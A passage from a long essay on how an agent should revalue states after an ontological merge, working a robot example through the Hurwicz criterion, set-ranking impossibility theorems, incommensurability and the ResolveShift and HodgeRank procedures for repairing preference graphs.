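The extremes also depend on the size of the group. Suppose the old values on a large map are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the merges are random. A place with one entry is worth 5 on average. With n entries, the maximum averages 10n/(n + 1), which is 6.67 for two entries, 8 for four and 9 for nine. The minimum averages 10/(n + 1), which is 3.33, 2 and 1 for the same groups. Repeating a value makes no difference, but each entry with its own value adds another chance of an extreme. A robot using the maximum would therefore tend to favour the rooms that its old map had got most wrong. Only α = 0.5 avoids this, because the two effects cancel and the average stays at 5.

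### The theorem of Hurwicz and Arrow

Looking only at the extremes has these faults, but Hurwicz argued that an agent without probabilities has little choice, because a few reasonable-looking conditions rule out every other method. He gave a first version of the proof in 1951. He and Kenneth Arrow published the finished version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), which offers the conditions as a possible definition of complete ignorance. Pettigrew's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simpler proof.

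Pettigrew's theorem is about options, each of which has a utility in every possible state of the world. To apply it to the robot, write each room as a row of old values: (10, 0) for AB, (6, 5) for CD, and (5.2, 5.2) for E, which has the same value in both columns. The theorem assumes four conditions on how the agent ranks such rows:

- Structure: every row is at least as good as itself, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
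- Weak dominance: a row that is at least as good as another in every column is at least as good overall, and a row that is better in every column is better overall.
- Permutation invariance: shuffling the values in a row doesn't change how good it is.
- Coarse-graining invariance: if neither of two rows distinguishes between two columns, merging those columns into one doesn't change how the rows compare.

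The argument depends mostly on coarse-graining invariance, the idea that how finely you divide up the possibilities shouldn't matter when nothing at stake depends on the division. For the robot, this is a weaker version of the demand to ignore duplicates, since it applies only when both rows repeat a value in the same two columns. Equal averaging violates even this, as in the earlier example of the investor who split a scenario according to whether there is life on Mars.

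The four conditions together imply that two rows with the same best and worst values must tie. Three columns are enough to show why:

1. Compare (0, 10, 10) with (10, 0, 0). Neither row distinguishes between the last two columns, so the rows compare in the same way as (0, 10) and (10, 0). Those two tie by permutation invariance, so the longer rows tie as well.
2. Shuffling (10, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 10), so (0, 0, 10) ties with (0, 10, 10).
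3. Now take any row (0, n, 10), with n between 0 and 10. By weak dominance, it is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10). Those two tie, so (0, n, 10) ties with both.

The middle value therefore makes no difference, and a row with a better best value and a better worst value must rank higher. For example, any row with worst value 1 and best value 11 ties with (1, 1, 11), which beats (0, 0, 10) in every column.

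The theorem's conditions don't single out Hurwicz's own formula. The maximum and the minimum satisfy them, and so do some mixtures in which α changes with M and m.

The tie between (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) is suspicious, because the second row is 10 better in the middle column and equal in the other two. A natural strengthening of weak dominance would rank one row above another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. Pettigrew points out that the four conditions are inconsistent with this stronger one. The same conflict came up with equal averaging, where no rule could both ignore duplicates and respond to every improvement.

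Pettigrew and Gustafsson made this point separately. Gustafsson also sorts the standard rules by the conditions they fail. The minimum and the Hurwicz mixture fail the stronger dominance condition. *Leximin* compares the worst values, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. It correctly ranks (0, 10, 10) above (0, 0, 10), but it fails coarse-graining invariance.

Pettigrew gave up coarse-graining invariance too. His follow-up post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), orders the values from worst to best and weights each by its position. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, (0, 10, 10) gets 5 and (0, 0, 10) gets 2. If no weight is zero, the rule satisfies the stronger dominance condition. Equal weights give the equal average, so the robot would be choosing from a family of rules that includes its original one. The robot would also need a separate list of weights for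 each group size.

Whether the robot should accept the original four conditions depends partly on whether it thinks its old credences still count. In a 1979 paper on decisions under ignorance, Eric Maskin includes a symmetry condition like permutation invariance in an attempt to capture ignorance. But the robot wasn't ignorant, since it had a credence of 0.9 in A. If that credence still counts, the robot shouldn't be free to swap the 10 and the 0. Permutation invariance looks reasonable again if the credence lost its meaning when A and B turned out to be one room.

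### Merged states as sets

Nothing pairs A with C rather than with D, although writing rooms as rows puts A and C in the same column. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, show why this matters. Suppose one action yields 4 in one state of the world and 2 in another, while a second action yields 3 and 1 in the same states. The first action is better in both states. If we know only that the possible results are {4, 2} and {3, 1}, we can no longer conclude that the first action is better in every state, because it might yield 2 when the second yields 3.

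They prove that only the extremes still matter, given two conditions that don't mention states. The first is consistency between menus, meaning that if some of the best options on a long menu are also on a shorter one, they must be exactly the best options there. The second is that if everything in one set is better than everything in another, adding the same object to both sets must leave the first at least as good as the second.

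A merged group is also a set with no columns, which makes it an example of a general problem in economics, namely how to extend a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets of those objects. Barberà and colleagues discuss three conditions that seem reasonable under complete uncertainty:

- *Dominance*: adding an object that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
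- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, adding the same new object to both can't make Y better than X, though it may produce a tie.
- *Strict independence*: if X is better than Y, X stays better after you add the same new object to both.

Suppose the objects all have different values, so we can name each one by its value. Dominance then ranks {10} above {10, 6}, and {10, 6} above {6}.

Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved in 1984 that, with three or more objects, no ranking of all the non-empty sets satisfies both dominance and strict independence. The proof takes two steps:

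1. By dominance, {10} is better than {10, 6}. Add 0 to both. By strict independence, {10, 0} is better than {10, 6, 0}.
2. By dominance, {6, 0} is better than {0}. Add 10 to both. By strict independence, {10, 6, 0} is better than {10, 0}.

These conclusions contradict each other. The proof doesn't require the agent to compare every pair of sets or to have a transitive ranking, so leaving some sets unranked doesn't avoid the contradiction.

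If we assume only ordinary independence, the same two steps show that {10, 0} and {10, 6, 0} are each at least as good as the other, so they tie. If the ranking is also transitive, the argument extends to larger sets, so every set ties with the pair of its best and worst members. This is the Hurwicz–Arrow result, derived from different conditions.

Also in 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that when there are six or more objects, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets can satisfy both dominance and independence, even in its ordinary form. The robot's building has six places if we include F, worth 12. From best to worst, they are F, A, C, E, D and B.

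Suppose first that {C} is better than {A, D}. Adding B to both makes {C, B} at least as good as {A, D, B}. Only a set's best and worst members matter, so we can add those that rank between them, and {C, E, D, B} is at least as good as {A, C, E, D, B}. But A is better than everything in {C, E, D, B}, so by dominance adding A makes that set better, which is a contradiction.

So {A, D} must be at least as good as {C}, and so better than {E}. Adding F to both makes {F, A, D} at least as good as {F, E}. Filling in again, {F, A, C, E, D} is at least as good as {F, A, C, E}. But the larger set only adds D, which is worse than everything in the smaller set, so dominance makes the larger set worse. Both possibilities fail, which proves the theorem.

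The number six can't be lowered, because suitable rankings exist for up to five objects. With exactly six, Maly (2022, *Ranking Sets of Objects*) reports that leaving one particular set unranked is enough. In the robot's building, that set would be {D, B}, the two worst places.

Geist and Endriss found 84 impossibility theorems of this kind by having a computer search about a million combinations of 20 principles for ranking sets, with up to eight objects.

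### Which condition each rule breaks

Kannai and Peleg credit Peter Fishburn with a simple explanation of the conflict. Dominance tends to exclude rankings based on the total value of a set, and independence tends to exclude rankings based on its average. The rules divide accordingly:

| Rule | Dominance | Independence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Broken | Kept | {10} ties with {10, 0} |
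| Minimum | Broken | Kept | {0} ties with {10, 0} |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Kept | Broken | {10, 5} is above {6}, but {12, 10, 5} is below {12, 6} |
| Equal average | Kept | Broken | {0, 10} is above {4}, but {0, 10, 20} is below {4, 20} |
| Total | Broken | Kept | {10, 6} is above {10} |

The equal average violates independence because a new member changes a larger group's average less. This is also why adding one door to each of AB and E could move AB above E.

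Weighting the old values by prior credence satisfies dominance if every place has nonzero credence. By the Kannai–Peleg theorem, it must then violate independence in at least one case when a building has six places of different value.

Someone who thinks of the merged room as a joint outcome might favor the total, but the robot can't use it because the robot's utilities have no meaningful zero. On the original scale, AB has a total of 10 and beats E, which has 5.2. Subtracting 5 from every old value changes nothing of substance, but AB then has a total of 0 and loses to E, which has 0.2.

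We could try to fix the maximum rule by using the minimum to break ties. This ranks {10} above {10, 0}, as dominance requires, but the rule no longer satisfies independence. It ranks {10, 0} above {5} because 10 is greater than 5. If we add the value 12 to both sets, their maximums tie, so the rule ranks {12, 5} above {12, 10, 0} because 5 is greater than 0.

Barberà and colleagues, following an earlier paper, wrongly state in their survey that the rule satisfies independence. Maly notes the mistake and credits Ritxar Arlegi with pointing it out first. For the mirror-image rule, which compares the worst members first, Geist and Endriss used a search to show that the conditions in the published characterisation contradict one another.

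### When one range lies inside another

The Kannai–Peleg theorem assumes that the agent can compare every pair of sets. Without that assumption, a simple rule satisfies both dominance and independence. It ranks X above Y if X's best and worst members are both at least as good as Y's, and at least one of them is better. If neither set ranks above the other and their extremes aren't the same, the rule leaves them unranked. Barberà and colleagues show that, with four or more objects, this is the only transitive ranking that satisfies both conditions and ignores how the objects are labelled.

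Taking the best or the worst old value works well in the building with the north, middle and south rooms, whose old values were {0, 4}, {3, 7} and {6, 10}. The south room has both the highest maximum and the highest minimum, followed by the middle room and then the north room, so every Hurwicz mixture of the two also ranks them in that order. This is much better than the three-way tie the robot got when it refused to reverse any old preference.

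This method can't rank the robot's own three rooms against each other. E's value of 5.2 lies inside CD's range of 5 to 6, which lies inside AB's range of 0 to 10. When one range lies inside another, the wider one has a better best member but a worse worst member. These are also the cases where the choice of α matters. A robot that dislikes wide ranges will pick a low α and go to E, while one that likes them will pick a high α and go to AB.

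### One merge or every merge

The impossibility theorems are about rankings of every non-empty set, of which six places form 63. A single merge produces only a few groups, and no old state belongs to more than one. Dominance compares a set with the same set plus one more member, and independence restricts how sets that share a member are ranked, so neither applies to groups with no members in common. Maly notes that arbitrarily large families of such *disjoint* sets can satisfy dominance and strict independence together. After its one merge, the robot could rank AB, CD and E in any order without breaking either condition.

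This escape is a little too easy, because leaving out sets can weaken dominance. Maly and Woltran point out in *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects* that if {10} and {0} are the only sets to rank, dominance allows an agent to rank {0} above {10}. Normally dominance puts {10} above {10, 0} and {10, 0} above {0}, but here {10, 0} is missing. They suggest a stronger condition, *maximal dominance*, which requires X to be above Y whenever X's best and worst members are at least as good as Y's and at least one of them is better. This would determine the order of the north, middle and south rooms, but it still wouldn't constrain the robot, because the robot's ranges lie inside one another.

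The theorems apply if the robot uses one rule for every merge it might encounter. In a building with six places of different value, a rule that assigns a number to every possible group ranks all 63 sets of places, even though most of those sets could never appear on the same map. Such a rule must violate dominance or independence somewhere. A procedure that values all the groups on a map together, such as rebuilding from pairwise comparisons, can avoid this because the value it gives a group may depend on what else is on the map.

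A designer could also list the groups that might realistically occur and try to rank only those. Maly and Woltran prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given list has a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions, so no known method is fast on every long list.

If the robot has to break one of the conditions, independence seems the better one to give up, because the robot can run into a violation of dominance while it works. Suppose that, after merging A and B, it learns that F is the same room too, so the group grows from {10, 0} to {12, 10, 0}. Dominance requires that AB now be worth more, but the minimum leaves it at 0. A violation of independence would appear only if the robot compared a building where F turned out to be part of AB with a building where F turned out to be part of CD. It will never have to choose between those two rooms, because F can't be in both. This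 is a reason to prefer the averages, and mixtures with α strictly between 0 and 1, to the maximum and the minimum.

Dominance rests on the assumption that every old value in the group should affect the merged state's value. If the robot decides that its 0 for B never had any basis, it has no reason to object to a tie between {10} and {10, 0}.

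## Discarding the preference

Every rule so far computes AB's value from the old values of A and B. But the robot ranked A above B because it thought they were two places. There is only one, so perhaps it should drop that preference instead of using the old values.

Dropping one preference doesn't help, though, because the robot also ranked A above E and E above B, and it can't keep both of those either. The same goes for every other place that ranked between A and B. The robot could deal with this in two ways:

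- *Stripping*: find the part of the old utilities that depended on the distinction between A and B, remove it, and keep the rest.
- *Suspending*: leave AB unranked against anything that used to rank between A and B.

### Stripping out part of the utility

To strip the old utilities, the robot first splits each one into two parts:

U(s) = V(f(s)) + W(s)

V(f(s)) depends only on which new state s maps to, so it is the same for A and B. W(s) is the part that depended on the distinction between A and B. The robot deletes W and sets U'(t) = V(t).

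Suppose the robot had thought of A and B as ordinary rooms worth 0, with a bonus of 10 at A. Without the bonus, AB is worth 0. But if it had thought of them as good rooms worth 10, with a penalty of 10 at B, then AB is worth 10 without the penalty. The old numbers are the same in both cases:

| Old view of the rooms | A | B | AB after stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus at A | 0 + 10 | 0 + 0 | 0 |
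| Penalty at B | 10 + 0 | 10 − 10 | 10 |
| Some of each | 5 + 5 | 5 − 5 | 5 |

AB can get any value v if W is 10 − v at A and −v at B. The robot needs a further condition on W to choose v, and the obvious conditions lead to the earlier rules. If W must sum to 0 within each group, AB gets the equal average. If W must average 0 when weighted by prior credence, AB gets the credence-weighted value. If W can only add value, and adds nothing to at least one member of each group, AB gets the minimum. If W can only subtract value, and subtracts nothing from at least one member of each group, AB gets the maximum.

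We can't tell from the robot's behavior on its old map which split is right, because a robot with a bonus at A would have made the same choices as one with a penalty at B, even between gambles.

Logicians have met a similar ambiguity when defining preference in terms of "good" and "bad". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives two definitions from van Benthem. One ranks x above y if, of the two, x is good and y isn't. The other ranks x above y if y is bad and x isn't. If x is good and y is neither good nor bad, only the first definition ranks x higher. Hansson and Liu suggested accepting either condition. That works for defining preference, but the robot already knew that it preferred A to B. To strip its utilities, it needs to know whether that was because A was good or B was bad.

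The robot could answer this if it had a neutral room for comparison. Its utilities have no natural zero, so it would have to take a neutral value from the building. The other three places on the old map have an average value of 5.4. If that is neutral, A had a bonus of 4.6, B had a penalty of 5.4, and AB is worth 5.4. But C and D also turned out to be one room, so their values are no more reliable than A's and B's. If the robot uses only E, AB and CD both get 5.2 and all three rooms tie. In either case, AB's value comes entirely from other rooms.

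### Taking the soul out of Ines's values

Ines is in a better position than the robot, because she can ask what she would have thought if her two concerns had come apart. Suppose again that, when she believed in souls, she would have given a value of 7 to her soul's moving into the copy, and that her concerns add up. Her old values were then:

| | Same body | Copied body |
|---|---|---|
| With her soul | 10 | 7 |
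| Without her soul | 3 | 0 |

She can remove the soul by using only the bottom row, as if nobody had one, or only the top row, as if everybody did. She prefers an ordinary night's sleep to the machine by 3 points in both rows. But an ordinary morning is worth 3 in the bottom row and 10 in the top row, so anything else she values at 5 is better than an ordinary morning if she uses the bottom row and worse if she uses the top.

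The argument for the bottom row is that Ines already had values for soulless people, and has now learned that everyone is soulless. But when she used to imagine someone without a soul, she probably imagined a person who lacked something that other people had, such as an inner life. On her new view, people still have an inner life, so the 3 was her value for people with a defect that ordinary people don't have. *Which values are stable under ontology* similarly claims that when we learned that people were collections of atoms and not immortal souls, we kept valuing them but redefined what we valued.

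The choice of row matters even more if her concerns aren't additive. Suppose Ines had cared only about having her own soul in her own body, so that the top left cell was 10 and the other three were 0. She would then be indifferent to the machine if we used the bottom row, but would mind it as much as ever if we used the top row.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding up separate utilities for different aspects of a choice requires strong assumptions about how independent those aspects are. Some authors go further and deny that overall preferences are built from such parts. They argue that people often form an overall preference when asked for it, then work out the partial ones to justify it. If they are right, there may be no fact about how much of Ines's 10 was for the soul.

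### When the discarded value came first

Some agents keep their concerns separate by ranking them lexically, so that a second concern matters only if the first one ties. This makes it clear what to remove, but removing it can have drastic effects.

One commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises gives the example of a believer who cares first about not displeasing God, and about everything else only after that. Suppose she is deciding how to spend Sunday:

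| | Pleasing God | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Church | 1 | 2 |
| Hiking | 0 | 9 |

She goes to church, and would have gone no matter how much she enjoyed hiking. When she stops believing in God, a church service that pleases God and an otherwise identical one that doesn't become the same state. She deletes the first column and goes hiking. This reverses the order of church and hiking, even though those two were never merged.

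Her second column had hardly ever affected what she did. If one option had a 50.0001% chance of pleasing God and another had 50%, she had to take the first. Her other values mattered only when the chances were exactly equal, so she had little opportunity to notice mistakes in them, and now her choices depend entirely on them.

Few real believers are like this. People often break what they take to be God's commands, which suggests that God's displeasure is one of many things they consider, and that losing it would be less of an upheaval. An agent with truly lexical priorities might also never discard the first one. Unless she is *certain* that there is no God, the remaining chance that God exists still outweighs everything else.

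The commenter suggests doing what God *would* want if God existed, as one might follow the example of a fictional character. This is like using the top row of Ines's table. It preserves the old ranking, but the believer also keeps going to church for the sake of a God she no longer thinks exists.

### Leaving the merged room unranked

If the robot can't find a principled way to split its utilities, it can suspend judgement about AB. It then uses the rule that kept ties from spreading, ranking X above Y only if X's worst old value is higher than Y's best.

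This rule never reverses an old preference, because it ranks two new states only when all the old comparisons between their members agree. It is also transitive, because if X's worst member ranks above Y's best, and Y's worst ranks above Z's best, then X's worst ranks above Z's best.

The drawback of discarding the preference is that it leaves few states ranked. The ranges of AB, CD and E all overlap, so none of the robot's three rooms ranks above another.

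Being unranked is different from being equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses *incommensurable* for options where neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual argument that such options exist is the *small improvement argument*. In Joseph Raz's example, someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two aren't equally good.

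The robot can apply the same test. Suppose better lighting raises E from 5.2 to 5.3. If E and AB had been equally good, E would now rank above AB. Under the suspending rule, E is still unranked against AB at 5.3, and would rank above AB only if its value rose above 10.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking by how an agent could fill them. Sometimes there is only one way, and the agent hasn't found it yet. The robot would be in this situation if it had valued A for a charging point and could go and see whether AB has one. Sometimes there are several ways, and nothing determines which is right. The robot is closer to this situation if it has only the numbers 10 and 0. Sometimes the agent can't fill the gap at all, because the options have advantages that it can't put on a common scale. That doesn't seem to be the robot's problem, because both numbers came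 from the same scale.

### Choosing between unranked rooms

The robot still has to go somewhere, but it can't choose any of the three rooms if its choice must be at least as good as every alternative. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, under which an agent may choose any option as long as no alternative is better. The robot may then go to AB, CD or E, and can pick whichever is nearest.

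The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this standard is too weak, because only a positive relation between two options can justify a choice. She argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, two options can be *on a par*. Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par in creativity, since neither was more creative, but they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them equal. It's hard to see AB and E as on a par, because Chang's examples involve two things with different merits, whereas the robot has contradictory records about one of its rooms.

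With Sen's standard, the robot can act, but AB becomes almost impossible to rule out. In the building with 100 places, where the best and the worst turned out to be the same, the robot may choose either the merged place or the best of the other 98. However good that alternative is, it can't rule out the merged place unless it beats the merged place's highest old value. When AB and E are the only options, the robot may choose either, but adding a better-lit copy of E rules out E and leaves AB acceptable. The robot could also make a series of permitted swaps that leaves it worse off than when it started.

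Uncertainty makes the choice harder still. Caspar Hare's "take the sugar" problem, adapted to the robot, involves two unreliable lifts. A coin toss decides where each one goes, and one of them includes a small treat worth 0.1:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lift with treat | AB + treat | E + treat |
| Plain lift | E | AB |

Philosophers disagree about whether the robot should take the lift with the treat. Hare thinks it should. Both lifts give an even chance of AB or E, so the one with the treat seems the obvious choice. But however the coin lands, the robot can't rank the two lifts' outcomes. If it takes the treat, it gets AB and a treat instead of E on heads, and E and a treat instead of AB on tails.

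The robot can get Hare's answer by letting AB have any value v from 0 to 10, and preferring one option to another when the first has a higher expected utility for every v. The lift with the treat has an expected utility of (v + 0.1 + 5.3)/2, and the plain lift has (5.2 + v)/2, so the first is higher by 0.1 whatever v is. If the robot compared only the ranges, 2.7 to 7.7 and 2.6 to 7.6, it would leave the two lifts unranked because they overlap. A robot that suspends judgement about AB should therefore treat v as the same unknown number wherever it appears.

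### A preference about nothing

The case for discarding the preference is that no one has a reason to respect a preference between a room and itself. Even philosophers who think values are largely beyond criticism can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of David Hume hold that reason can show a preference to be wrong only if the preference is inconsistent or derived from other preferences through a false belief. A preference for AB over AB is inconsistent. If the robot wanted to be at A only because it thought A had a charger and B didn't, the preference also rested on a false belief.

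This argument applies only to the preference for A over B. The robot can consistently prefer AB to E or E to AB, but not both, and the argument doesn't determine which preference to give up.

*Which values are stable under ontology* suggests that there may be nothing to discard. On this view, a person who loses faith in God either valued something real that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly, or really valued having accurate beliefs and honestly thought God existed. But a belief may come with more than one real thing. Ines's belief in a soul went along with both an unbroken body and a continuous mental life. The copy has her memories and character but not her original body, so Ines needs to know which of the two she valued.

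In *Beware Selective Nihilism*, Dai (2012) warns against discarding some values because they rest on a confused concept while keeping others that do too. Dai's example is the value people place on physical continuity, which makes them reluctant to use a teleporter that destroys the original. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, had argued that caring about physical continuity makes no sense because it doesn't exist at the level of fundamental physics. Dai replies that pain and happiness don't seem to exist at that level either. People agree in everyday cases about which objects are continuations of which, and disagree only in exotic ones. Dai thinks the same is true of pain and happiness.

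In the comments, Tyrrell McAllister objects that a concept doesn't have to be fundamental, as long as it reduces to something that is. Pain and happiness might do so, while some talk of physical continuity might refer to nothing at all, in which case it would be consistent to discard only the latter. Dai answers that Yudkowsky had shown only that physical continuity can't consist in particles keeping their identities, not that it can't consist in anything else. Yudkowsky says that he never stopped caring about continuity and had only moved his concern to continuity of cause or pattern.

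Another commenter doubts that people value physical continuity, since *Star Trek*'s writers saw no problem with teleporters. Carl Shulman replies that viewers think of the teleporter as instant travel, and would react very differently if it slowly burned the original to ashes and grew a copy in a vat. If he is right, it's easy to conclude wrongly that people lack a value because one example didn't bring it out.

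McAllister's test supports dropping the robot's preference for A over B, because nothing in the building corresponds to the difference between them. It doesn't support deleting B's penalty while keeping A's bonus. A and B both turned out not to be separate places, so a robot that keeps the 10 and discards the 0 is a selective nihilist on a small scale. But if the robot consistently discarded every preference that rests on a mistaken entry, it would have none left, because E is the only correct entry on the old map and each of the ten old preferences involves at least one other entry. The robot would then be unable to rank any of its three rooms, just as it was when it suspended judgement.

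Dai advises keeping all of our apparent values until we know more about how to handle ontological crises, because we may be unable to recover a value after living without it for long enough. The robot can't value AB at both 10 and 0, but whatever it does in the meantime, it can store both numbers and any reasons it has for them. If it removes B's penalty, values AB at 10 and deletes the old entries, it will have no record that it once rated one side of the room as the worst place in the building.

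## Rebuilding the ranking from pairwise comparisons

A robot that suspends judgement keeps only the comparisons that still agree after the merge. Another robot could keep all of them, restate them in terms of the new rooms, and look for the ranking that fits them best. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* turns this idea into a procedure called ResolveShift, which carries over comparisons instead of values.

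### Moving the arrows

As in niplav's earlier notes, the old preferences form a graph of nodes and arrows. Each arrow now also has a weight, which for the robot is the difference in utility. The weight is 4 from A to C and 0.8 from C to E. In a consistent graph, weights add up along a path, so the arrow from A to E must have a weight of 4.8, and it does.

The agent also needs a map from old states to new ones. For each old state x and new state X, the map gives a coefficient c(x, X) between 0 and 1, the degree to which x turned out to be X. ResolveShift then works as follows:

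1. Take an old arrow from x to y, with weight w.
2. For every new state X that x turned out to be, and every new state Y that y turned out to be, add c(x, X) × c(y, Y) × w to the arrow from X to Y.
3. Do this for every old arrow.
4. Repair the new graph, which may contradict itself, using a separate method.

The coefficients for an old state normally add up to 1. If they add up to less, niplav calls the old state a partially confused concept. If they are all 0, it was wholly confused and nothing in the world corresponds to it. An agent that stops believing in ghosts can set every coefficient for "seeing a ghost" to 0, which removes every arrow to or from that state. niplav rules out totals above 1, which would mean the old state was more real than the agent had thought.

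### Land, air and water animals

In the essay's animal example, the arrow from land to air animals has a weight of 1, and the arrow from air to water animals has a weight of 2. Land animals must then beat water animals by 3. (The essay gives this arrow a weight of 1, which breaks its own rule about paths, but the final order is the same either way.) The coefficients for the four new categories are:

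| | Mammals | Insects | Birds | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Air | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Water | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three old arrows contribute to the new arrow from insects to mammals. Land over air adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05, land over water adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.15, and air over water adds 0.45 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.09, for a total of 0.29. The other arrows come out the same way:

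| Pair | First over second | Second over first |
|---|---|---|
| Insects and mammals | 0.29 | 0.225 |
| Mammals and birds | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| Insects and birds | 0.225 | 0 |
| Insects and fish | 2.16 | 0 |
| Mammals and fish | 1.53 | 0 |
| Birds and fish | 0.81 | 0 |

Mammals and insects also get arrows to themselves, because each draws on more than one old category. The agent now prefers mammals to insects, insects to birds, and birds to mammals. No ranking can agree with all three preferences, because they form a cycle.

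### The robot's arrows

The robot's map is simpler, since each old place turned out to be exactly one room and every coefficient is 1. The arrow from A to B becomes a loop from AB to itself, with a weight of 10, and the arrow from C to D becomes a loop on CD with a weight of 1. A loop has no bearing on how AB compares with any other room, so both loops drop out. The other eight arrows add up to these:

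| Pair | First over second | Second over first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD and AB | 6 + 5 = 11 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 |
| E and AB | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| CD and E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Every pair of rooms has arrows in both directions, so the graph needs a repair. The essay offers two methods.

### Changing as few arrows as possible

EGEDmin (EGED stands for edge-graph-edit distance) ignores the weights and searches for the complete order that takes the fewest edits to reach. Each edit adds or removes one arrow, so reversing an arrow takes two edits.

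To get any order of AB, CD and E, the robot must remove the two loops and one arrow from each of the three pairs. That is always five edits, so all six orders tie. Counting the old comparisons separately doesn't break the tie. There are two in each direction between AB and CD and one in each direction for each of the other pairs, so every order contradicts four of the eight.

After a merge, EGEDmin can never do much better than this. Suppose the old values all differ. If two merged groups have overlapping ranges, there are arrows both ways between them, and ranking them in either order takes one edit. If their ranges don't overlap, there is only one arrow, and keeping it takes no edits. These one-way arrows never form a cycle, because each runs from a higher range to a lower one. So EGEDmin keeps all of them and allows every complete order that agrees with them. They are the same comparisons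 that remained when the robot suspended judgement, so EGEDmin lists the possible ways to fill the gaps without choosing between them.

In the building with 100 places, where the best and the worst turned out to be the same, the other 98 keep their order, but the merged place can go in any of 99 positions. In the building with the north, middle and south rooms, the south room stays above the north room, and the middle room can go anywhere. EGEDmin loses some useful information here, because it uses only the fact that there were arrows both ways between the middle and north rooms, although three of the four old comparisons favoured the middle one.

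The essay suggests treating the tied orders as votes. One method is the *Borda count*, which gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. The three possible orders for the second building give the south room 5 points, the middle room 3 and the north room 1, which is a sensible result. The delivery robot's six orders give each room 6 points, so its rooms are still tied.

*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) instead treats votes that form a cycle as a collective tie, removes them, and ranks the options by the remaining votes. If each of the robot's eight remaining comparisons is one vote, the votes cancel in opposing pairs and none are left.

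### Fitting values to the arrows

The other repair method, HodgeRank, uses the weights. Jiang, Lim and colleagues introduced it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank things like films when most viewers have rated only a few of them. HodgeRank gives each option a value so that the differences between values match the arrows as closely as possible, measured by the sum of squared errors.

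Let a, c and e be the new values of AB, CD and E. If we subtract opposing arrows first, HodgeRank minimises

(c − a − 2)² + (e − a − 0.4)² + (c − e − 0.6)².

No values can make all three terms 0. The last two arrows would put CD above AB by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, but the direct arrow has a weight of 2. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each value is 0, which gives

- 2c − a − e = 2.6
- 2e − a − c = −0.2
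- 2a − c − e = −2.4

These equations determine only the differences between a, c and e, so we can set a + c + e = 0. The left sides then become 3c, 3e and 3a, so c = 0.867, e = −0.067 and a = −0.8.

The order is CD, E, AB, the same as for the equal average, but the gaps are different. CD is 0.933 above E, and E is 0.733 above AB, a ratio of about 1.27. With the equal average, the gaps were 0.3 and 0.2, a ratio of 1.5.

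We can check this in two ways. First, Jiang and colleagues show that when every pair has an arrow and all pairs count equally, an option's value is its net total divided by the number of options. CD's net total is 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, and 2.6 / 3 is 0.867, as before. Second, we can check the errors. The direct arrow from CD to AB exceeds the path through E by 1, and the fit spreads this difference evenly by subtracting a third from the direct arrow and adding a third to each of the other two. The fitted values are 1.667, 0.733 and 0.933, and the last two add up to the first.

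ResolveShift's pseudocode keeps opposing arrows separate instead of subtracting one from the other. For the robot, every pair has arrows both ways, so this halves all three values and leaves the ratio at 1.27.

Applying HodgeRank to the animals in the same way, with opposing arrows subtracted, gives insects 0.61, mammals 0.40, birds 0.11 and fish −1.13. The agent originally preferred land animals and liked water animals least. Insects come first because they include land and air animals but no water animals.

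Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising absolute rather than squared errors, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. For the robot, this leaves many solutions, because the total error is at its minimum of 1 whenever CD is at least 0.6 above E, E is at least 0.4 above AB, and CD is no more than 2 above AB. These solutions all give the order CD, E, AB, but the ratio of the gap between CD and E to the gap between E and AB can be anything from 0.43 to 4.

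### Adding arrows or averaging them

The ratio changed because ResolveShift adds up the arrows. Four old comparisons contribute to the difference between AB and CD, but only two to each difference involving E. If one group has k entries and another has l, the net arrow between them is kl times the difference between their average old values. For CD and AB, that is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

We can use this to find the value that HodgeRank gives each new state, assuming that the agent subtracts opposing arrows and that every pair counts equally. Suppose the old map had N entries and the new one has n states. Adding up the net arrows for a group of k entries and dividing by n gives it a value of

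(N / n) × k × (group average − average of all the old entries).

The average of the robot's five old values is 5.24, so CD gets (5/3) × 2 × (5.5 − 5.24) = 0.867, which matches the earlier result. The problem is that the factor k gives a better-than-average room extra credit for each time the old map listed it, and gives a worse-than-average room an extra penalty.

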